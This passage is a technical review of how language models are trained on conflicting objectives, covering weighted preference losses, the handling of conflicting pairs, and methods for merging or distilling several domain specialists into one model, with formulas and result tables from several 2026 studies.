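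On a single opposed pair, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so the correction only shortens the step. Training still ends at the DPO optimum for a contested pair, with the objectives' weights replacing the annotators' shares. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore multiply the odds of the first objective's choice by $4^{10}$, or about a million. A weight that looks like a compromise can give one objective complete precedence if training runs long enough. A developer who wants safety to take precedence only when the potential harm is serious can't express that with one fixed weight, and would have to apply the rule when labelling each pair.

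Chen and colleagues prove that any point their method converges to is a stationary point of the weighted loss, which is also true of ordinary weighted training. Their method takes a different path during training and may reach a better stationary point, or reach one sooner, but the weights still set the compromise.

They also report better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails. With GPT-5.1 as the judge and harmlessness given priority, their models' answers were preferred in most comparisons, but in one setting those answers won only 43%. They tuned $c$ separately for different models, using values from 0.4 to 0.8, so a developer would probably need to tune it too.

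### Whether to keep conflicting pairs

In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that excluding conflicting pairs lowered a model's average reward in all nine of their settings. This result seems to contradict the case for selection.

Their method, OGC-DPO, decides which labels to buy when annotation is expensive. It considers each combination of a response pair and an objective separately, and scores it by

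$$|q - p_k| \times \text{novelty}$$

Here $q$ is the current model's probability that the first response is better, and $p_k$ is the estimated probability that the first response is better on objective $k$. Novelty is lower if earlier labels for the same objective would change the model in a similar way.

The score favours conflicting pairs without an explicit rule. Suppose the first response has a 0.9 probability of being preferred under the helpfulness objective and 0.2 under the harmlessness objective. These probabilities are 0.7 apart, so at least one of the two gaps is 0.35 or more for any value of $q$. When the objectives agree on a pair, both gaps can shrink to zero.

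Vu and colleagues trained three models on three datasets with two, four or five objectives, using 1,800 labels for each run. They gave each objective its own DPO loss and combined the gradients with the capped method of Chen and colleagues. They then repeated the training without conflicting pairs, using the same number of labels on other pairs. Excluding the conflicting pairs reduced reward most for two of the models on PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, reward fell only slightly.

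Excluding conflicting pairs may have hurt results partly because it interfered with the selection rule. These pairs made up 29 to 80% of those OGC-DPO chose, depending on the dataset and round, so excluding them meant labeling many pairs that it had scored lower. The same reward models also supplied the labels and graded the results. All nine outcomes went against exclusion, which would happen once in 512 times if each were an independent coin toss. The evidence is weaker than that because the settings share models, datasets and reward models.

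The two studies also mean different things by a conflict. Zhang and colleagues mean a label that contradicts the true overall preference, which is usually an error. In Vu and colleagues' study, a conflict is a pair of responses that two objectives rank differently. Both labels can then be correct, and the final score counts each objective.

They also differ in what information the training procedure gets about the objectives. Zhang and colleagues pool every aspect in one DPO loss, which doesn't distinguish a label for honesty from one for helpfulness. Vu and colleagues keep the objectives in separate losses but don't name the objective in the model's prompt. Unlike a model trained with paired fine-tuning, theirs can't switch between objectives on request and has to produce responses that do reasonably well on all of them.

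One of their examples shows how conflicting labels can help with that. A user asks how to make a phishing website more sophisticated. One response refuses and offers guidance on building a legitimate site, while the other only refuses. The first scores 16.9 points higher for helpfulness and 6.2 points lower for harmlessness, so the objectives conflict. Collecting both labels and weighting them equally would cancel them out, as a 50/50 split between annotators does. But if the model already tends to refuse without offering help, OGC-DPO is more likely to collect the helpfulness label, which teaches the model to suggest a legitimate alternative. Harmlessness labels on other pairs can still discourage the model from answering dangerous requests.

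Other conflicts are less useful. In another pair, both responses use almost the same words to refuse to give a senator's home address, and the objectives rank them differently only because of small differences in score. A filter that removes every conflict discards this pair along with the phishing example.

The studies also used very different amounts of data. Zhang and colleagues started with about 63,000 labelled UltraFeedback pairs and could discard 70% of them, including many without conflicts. Vu and colleagues had only 1,800 labels and chose each one for the change it was expected to make. A method that loses little by discarding most of a large dataset may still be a poor choice when few labels are available.

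The two results are compatible because filtering makes sense when a conflicting label is likely to be a mistake, and keeping the pair makes sense when the label accurately reflects an objective the developer cares about. To tell which case applies, a developer could have several people label the same pair on the same aspect. If they often disagree, the label is probably noise or the pair is a near-tie. If they consistently give a label that conflicts with the one for another aspect, that points to a real trade-off.

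A direct test would apply both filters to one dataset, train once with a pooled loss and once with separate losses, and measure each objective as well as overall quality. If filtering helped only with the pooled loss, the harm would come from combining the objectives without distinguishing them during training, not from the conflicting pairs.

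## Training specialists separately and combining them

The preference methods above train one model on all the data and change how it handles the conflicts. Developers can instead train several copies of one model, each on a single domain and usually with reinforcement learning, and then combine these specialists into a final model. Other domains cannot interfere with a specialist while it trains, and each team can choose its own data, reward and settings. But the domains still have to share one set of parameters in the final model, so combining the specialists may lose some of their gains.

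### Averaging the weights

The cheapest way to combine specialists is to merge their parameters, as SK Telecom did to initialise its hybrid model. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting model and $\theta_k$ specialist $k$. A common method called task arithmetic adds up the changes that each specialist made:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_0 + \sum_k c_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_0)$$

The coefficient $c_k$ controls how much of a specialist's change the merged model keeps. Suppose a model has two parameters, and training on mathematics changes them by $(0.4, 0.2)$ while training on code changes them by $(0, -0.2)$. A plain average sets both coefficients to 0.5, which gives a total change of $(0.2, 0)$ and halves the mathematics specialist's change to the first parameter. Setting both coefficients to 1 gives $(0.4, 0)$ and keeps that change in full. The changes to the second parameter cancel either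 way, which is an example of interference. Another method, TIES, handles such cases by choosing one sign for each parameter.

### Distilling from several teachers

In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the specialists become teachers, and a new student learns from their scores on its own writing. The student usually starts as a copy of the shared starting model. Training repeats four steps:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt from one of the domains.
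2. The prompt's domain label selects the matching teacher.
3. The teacher reads the response and computes how likely it would have been to write each token.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one.

For the token $y_t$, the training signal is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

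where $\pi_T$ is the selected teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the signal is 0.47. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.61.

SFT on pooled traces is off-policy, so the student learns what to do after a teacher's sentences but not after its own mistakes. In distillation, the teacher scores the student's own responses, including errors that no teacher's trace would contain. SFT penalises the student for giving low probability to anything in the teacher's traces, whereas distillation minimises the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, which penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability. The drawback of distillation is that the student has to write new responses throughout training.

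Several developers of large models use the method. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) cites technical reports that describe more than ten teachers for DeepSeek-V4 and nine for Kimi K3, divided by domain and reasoning effort. It also cites Nemotron-Cascade 2, whose developers used distillation to recover skills the model had lost during reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) adds GLM-5 and notes two exceptions, Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, whose developers instead used SFT on the specialists' traces.

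### Comparing the methods from one starting point

Gao and colleagues first fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B-Base, a small open model, on pooled demonstrations of mathematics, code and instruction following. Each domain supplied roughly a third of the response tokens. From the resulting checkpoint, they trained three specialists with reinforcement learning and then tried several ways to get one model with all three skills. Each domain score below is the average of two tests:

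| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled SFT (starting point) | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 23.44 | 19.21 | 36.87 | 26.51 |
| Weight merge, plain average | 19.95 | 19.79 | 43.86 | 27.87 |
| Plain distillation | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 |
| Weight merge, task arithmetic | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 30.46 |
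| Corrected distillation | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 |
| Three students, one teacher each | 23.15 | 21.71 | 49.80 | 31.55 |
| Three specialists | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 |

The specialists and the single-teacher students are each a set of three models, so a system using them would need each prompt's domain to choose a model. The pooled SFT model is the starting point for everything else in the table, so its low score isn't evidence that SFT combines specialists badly. Rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on responses that pass a filter, is the closer comparison. It did well on mathematics but lowered the instruction-following score.

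Task arithmetic, which needs no further training, beat both joint reinforcement learning and plain distillation. Training the domains separately therefore helped in this study, but distillation did not account for the improvement until Gao and colleagues corrected it.

Plain distillation scored 3.5 points below the three single-teacher students, partly because those students trained on larger batches of responses. When Gao and colleagues used larger batches for plain distillation too, it scored 29.28, which left a gap of about 2.3 points. Corrected distillation also used the larger batches, so the corrections themselves added about 2 points.

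### Testing whether the teachers conflict

An obvious suspect is disagreement between the teachers. To test it, Gao and colleagues had all three teachers score every token that the student wrote, and measured

$$c_t = \max_d \log \pi_d(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) - \min_d \log \pi_d(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_d$ is the teacher for domain $d$. The average was 0.126 nats, which corresponds to the most favourable teacher giving a token about 13% more probability than the least favourable one. Only 0.62% of tokens had a disagreement above 1 nat. The share was highest in instruction following, at 3.9%.

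Gao and colleagues then removed the 1%, 5% or 20% of tokens on which the teachers disagreed most, which lowered the overall score by 0.52, 0.73 and 0.75 points, respectively. In another run, they averaged the three teachers' log-probabilities wherever the teachers were within 1 nat of each other, and the score fell by 0.83 points. They conclude that disagreement between teachers, measured this way, is unlikely to be the main problem.

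The low level of disagreement is good evidence about these three teachers, but they were likely to agree because all three started as the same fine-tuned model and each then trained on different prompts. Two teachers that had learned opposite styles could disagree much more on this measure.

The masking result is harder to interpret. Since the teachers started out identical, they differ mainly on tokens where one of them has learned something new. Masking those tokens removes much of what the student is supposed to learn, so the score could fall even if some of the tokens were harmful.

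The measure is also better suited to detecting direct conflict than interference. It shows whether the teachers would give incompatible targets for the same text, but each prompt in this training has only one teacher. The remaining risk is that learning from the mathematics teacher on one prompt damages instruction following on another. This could happen even if the two teachers agree about every token the student writes in one domain. Comparing the gradients from different domains would test for interference more directly.

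### One per cent of the tokens

Gao and colleagues found a simpler problem in the amount of text from each domain. The loss counts every token equally, so a domain's share of the training signal depends on its number of prompts $n_d$ and its average response length $L_d$:

$$s_d = \frac{n_d L_d}{\sum_j n_j L_j}$$

Instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts, but its responses averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and code. It therefore supplied only 0.99% of the tokens. It was also the domain that lost most from joint distillation, falling 6.2 points below its single-teacher student, while mathematics fell 1.9 points below. Adding enough prompts to reach a third of the tokens would have taken about 34 times as many, so Gao and colleagues changed the weights instead. Their corrections are:

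- **Equal token shares.** Each instruction-following token counts 32.7 times, and each token in the other domains counts about 0.7 times. This raised the overall score from 28.05 to 29.22.
- **More weight where the student is further behind.** Even with equal token shares, a domain's influence shrinks as the student catches up with its teacher, and the domains do so at different speeds. This correction measures the remaining gap in token probabilities and gives more weight to the domains with larger gaps. It raised the score to 29.94.
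- **Up-to-date signals.** With larger batches, the student makes several updates on the same set of responses, and its old probabilities become outdated. Recomputing them before each update added 0.81 points to the version with larger batches and the other two corrections.

Giving each domain an equal share of tokens raised the instruction-following score by 3.9 points without changing any teacher's preferences, which is strong evidence that unequal volume had lowered the score. If the domains interfered with each other, giving one more weight would also raise its score, but the other scores should fall. Mathematics lost 0.7 points and code gained 0.3, so there is little sign of such a trade-off.

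But instruction following didn't need a third of the signal. The gap correction reduced the domain's share to about 17% late in training, and its score still rose by another 2 points. When Gao and colleagues reversed that correction, giving more weight to domains with smaller gaps, the instruction-following weight kept growing and training collapsed at step 74.

After all three corrections, the student was 0.31 points below the single-teacher students, so conflict between the teachers can explain only a small loss in this experiment.

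### Later tests of the same models

*Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study using the same released models, found almost no benefit from these corrections. Plain distillation scored 31.36 and Open-MOPD's corrected version scored 31.39, compared with 31.48 for task arithmetic alone and 31.10 for the specialists. The two distilled students may have started from the merged model, in which case distillation added nothing to it, or from the pooled SFT model, in which case plain distillation recovered slightly more than the specialists' whole gain without any correction for volume. Either way, the results suggest that the harm from unequal volume depends on details of the training.

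Yang and colleagues also question using token probabilities to decide how much a student still has to learn, because a student can solve problems as well as its teacher while writing differently. By their running estimate of the student's accuracy, this happened in mathematics on 170 of 200 training steps. Their method starts from the merged specialists, gives less weight to a domain as the student's accuracy approaches the teacher's, and raises the weight again if accuracy drops. The final model scored 32.22, compared with 31.53 when the same method started from the pooled SFT model. Most of the improvement over plain distillation therefore came from merging first. Code got the largest share of the training signal, but its score ended about 1 point below where it started.

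Xie and colleagues tested whether distillation is needed. They repeated the Open-MOPD comparison, but ran SFT only on the specialists' correct traces and with a learning rate chosen for SFT. This raised SFT to 32.1, compared with 32.6 for distillation and 32.5 for the specialists. Tuning SFT on the original data reached only 25.1, so most of the gain came from the filtered traces. They chose the SFT settings using the same tests they report, which somewhat inflates its score. Distillation also kept a 2.6-point lead on instruction following.

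Their main study used separate validation data and gave every method its own learning rate. It covered four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One set of specialists combined mathematics, instruction following and database tasks, and another combined three kinds of interactive task, including online shopping. They measured how much of the specialists' total gain over the starting model each method recovered. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

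| Method | Mixed domains | Three interactive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct traces | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Best weight merge | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 102.3% | 100.3% |

All these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. But distillation used 15 to 23 times as much computing time for training as SFT, not counting the one-time generation of the specialists' traces. Joint reinforcement learning also did well, so training on the domains separately was not necessary for a good result.

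The SFT students learned from the pooled traces of several teachers, all of which had started as copies of the student, and lost almost no performance. Having several teachers is therefore not harmful in itself. When Chaabane and colleagues mixed traces from unrelated teachers, their student did worse than with the best single teacher. The teachers' closeness to the student may explain the difference, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

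Merging recovered less of the gain in small models, averaging 87% over the two sets of specialists at 1.7 billion parameters and 99% at 8 billion. Across all four models, it recovered 88% of the gain on the three interactive tasks and 97% on the mixed domains. Xie and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater overlap between the interactive tasks.

### Teachers that do oppose each other

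Other experiments have found that gradients from different teachers can oppose each other. In *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) started with models that had specialised in role-play or medicine and had lost some general ability. They used the original model as the teacher for general prompts and the specialised model as the teacher for prompts from its domain. During joint training, the inner product of the two teachers' gradients was mostly negative.

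That opposition follows largely from the set-up. The student begins as an exact copy of the specialised teacher, so at first there is no difference between them to correct. Once the general teacher moves the student away from that start, the specialised teacher's gradient points back towards it. The opposition did not damage the medical model's specialised skill, which stayed slightly above its teacher's level. But plain distillation recovered little of the model's general ability, raising its average score there from 41.0 to 42.3, compared with 53.4 for the original model.

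The CaMOPD method takes three steps on general prompts and then one on specialised prompts, so the two gradients never cancel within a single update. It also concentrates on the responses with the largest gap between student and teacher. The full method raised the medical model's general average to 45.8. Alternating the updates accounted for 1.44 points of that gain, and for 0.41 points in the role-play experiment. There, a mixture with three general prompts for each role-play prompt scored 46.1 without alternation, compared with 43.8 for plain distillation. The proportions of the data therefore seem to have mattered more than alternating the updates.

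Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, found that the result depends on which teachers a developer combines. With Qwen3-4B as the student, training on mathematics and code together worked slightly better than training on them separately. Adding mathematics to medicine raised the mathematics score but lowered the medical average from 47.9 to 39.5, below the untrained student's 41.0. Pairing medicine with code had a similar effect. In both pairings with medicine, the two domains' gradients opposed each other in a large share of the model's layers.

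This is better evidence of interference than CaMOPD's, because the opposition comes with a large loss and isn't built into the starting point. But the medical teacher came from Qwen3-8B, while the mathematics and code teachers came from Qwen3-4B, like the student. The medical teacher's distance from the student could make what the student learned from it easier to overwrite.

Unequal volume may also have contributed. When Tian and colleagues applied Open-MOPD's corrections to medicine and code, the medical average rose from 40.8 to 47.3, almost the level of separate training. But when all three domains were combined, the same corrections lowered the medical average from 41.0 to 38.8. Reweighting the domains therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem.

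Tian and colleagues' own method also has the other domains' teachers score each response. It gives a token more weight when the teachers would correct it in the same direction and less when they would correct it in opposite directions. It also removes part of any gradient that opposes another teacher's. The method raised the medical average to about 48 in both pairings. The token weights contributed more than the gradient correction. Removing the weights lowered the combined average by 1.2 points for mathematics and medicine and by 1.9 for code and medicine, while removing the gradient correction lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4.

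Reducing the weight of contested tokens helped here, although masking them hurt in Open-MOPD. Masking discards the tokens, whereas this method only reduces their weight and also increases the weight of tokens on which the teachers agree. The teachers here were also less alike than those in Open-MOPD. Tian and colleagues found that disagreement between teachers predicts gradient conflict to some extent. In batches of medical responses, the two teachers' gradients opposed each other 46% of the time when disagreement was lowest and 76% of the time when it was highest.

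Correcting gradients may have a small effect partly because optimisers don't apply them directly. AdamW, a standard optimiser, adds momentum from earlier steps and rescales each parameter's change, so a corrected gradient can still produce a step that makes another domain worse. *UP-MOPD* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) corrects the final step instead. This method averaged 60.0 over eight measures, compared with 59.0 for correcting the gradient.

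### Teachers' influence outside their own domains

Even when each prompt is assigned to only one teacher, that teacher can influence the student on other subjects. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, trained students on mathematics prompts alone and found that the students' code scores also moved towards the teacher's. The effect was strongest when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

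They then combined a teacher that was better at mathematics with one that was better at science and instruction following. As the mathematics teacher's share of the prompts grew, the student's science, code and instruction-following scores fell towards that teacher's lower level. When they swapped the teachers' subjects, the student's scores still moved towards those of whichever teacher had more prompts.

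In another experiment, the science teacher came from the same base model as the student, while the mathematics teacher came from a different one. The science teacher was also very good at mathematics. Adding mathematics prompts made the student worse at mathematics because they replaced science prompts, which were scored by the teacher the student could learn more from. A student's score in one subject can therefore depend on the teacher assigned to another, and it can be low even when the subject has plenty of data.

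Li and colleagues call this a seesaw. Most of the students' scores fall between the levels each teacher would produce alone, so the students look more like compromises than like models damaged by conflict. A developer might avoid some of the losses by checking every teacher on every subject before combining them.

### Specialists that have drifted further apart

The specialists in Open-MOPD and in Xie and colleagues' main study trained only with reinforcement learning, which tends to keep a model close to its starting point. Developers often put their specialists through large-scale SFT as well. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, tested that case with a 35-billion-parameter model and six specialists, for tasks including visual perception, general reasoning and the use of business software. These are the shares of the specialists' average gain that each method recovered:

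| Method | Gain recovered |
|---|---|
| SFT on correct traces | 10.7% |
| Weight merge, plain average | 24.1% |
| Plain distillation | 30.0% |
| Weight merge, TIES | 42.3% |
| Open-MOPD | 69.2% |
| Best earlier method | 79.8% |
| Their method, one round | 91.3% |
| Their method, with refinement | 97.0% |

Liang and colleagues first take a plain average of the student and all six specialists. The merged model is mediocre, but its most likely next tokens overlap more with each specialist's than the original student's do, which makes the specialists' scores easier to learn from. They then distill using prompts that a specialist solves and the original student doesn't, giving each teacher equal weight regardless of response length. A frozen copy of the merged model acts as an extra teacher to limit the loss of existing skills. If some skills still lag well behind, they merge the student with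 the specialists in those skills again and run ten more updates.

The percentages exaggerate the differences, because the specialists averaged only 3.57 points more than the student. Recovering 97.0% of that gap instead of 79.8% adds about 0.6 points. Many of the tests are also internal to the company. In a second experiment with public data and Qwen3-4B, the full method recovered 97.5% of the gap, and the best earlier method 94.1%.

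Plain distillation hurt the business-software tasks most, lowering their average score from 72.9 to 69.3. Responses to these tasks averaged 5,400 tokens, among the longest of the six domains. A shortage of tokens therefore can't explain this loss in joint distillation, although it fits Open-MOPD's instruction-following results.

SFT recovered about 98% of the gain in Xie and colleagues' study and 11% in this one. The greater distance between the specialists in this study is a likely reason, but tuning may matter too. Xie and colleagues found that SFT worked best with a learning rate about five times as high as distillation's, and that changing the rate moved SFT's validation score by up to 11 points. Giving every method the same training budget doesn't ensure that each had suitable settings.

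Another experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that SFT on a distant teacher can harm a student's performance on other subjects. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on three interactive tasks, using teachers with 8 billion parameters. SFT recovered 99% of the teachers' gain and distillation recovered 73%, but the SFT student lost 14.8 points on other subjects, while the distilled student lost 3.3. In Liang and colleagues' test, all six domains count towards the score, so the recovery rate would fall if one specialist's traces damaged performance in another's domain.

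### If two teachers scored the same prompt

All of these experiments assign each prompt to one main teacher, so they reveal little about direct conflict. The distillation loss does predict what would happen if two teachers had equal say over the same prompt. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be their distributions over complete responses. The student that minimises the average KL divergence to both is

$$\pi(y \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z}\sqrt{\pi_1(y \mid q)\,\pi_2(y \mid q)}$$

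where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the geometric mean of the teachers, while SFT on equal numbers of their responses gives the ordinary average. With three possible responses, the two can differ considerably:

| Response | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | SFT on both | Distillation from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

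SFT produces a student that switches between A and B, the teachers' top answers. Distillation produces one that favours C, which is neither teacher's top answer but is acceptable to both. C could be a sensible compromise between two groups of annotators, but it would be a poor result if A and B were both good answers and C was vague.

Gao and colleagues applied the same rule one token at a time when they averaged the teachers' log-probabilities for tokens with little disagreement. The lower score there is not surprising, because an instruction-following teacher has little to add on a mathematics problem. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a more cautious rule that also uses every teacher on every token. If the teachers disagree, the student follows the one for the prompt's domain unless another teacher clearly opposes the change. In that case, training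 skips the token and the student keeps its existing preference.
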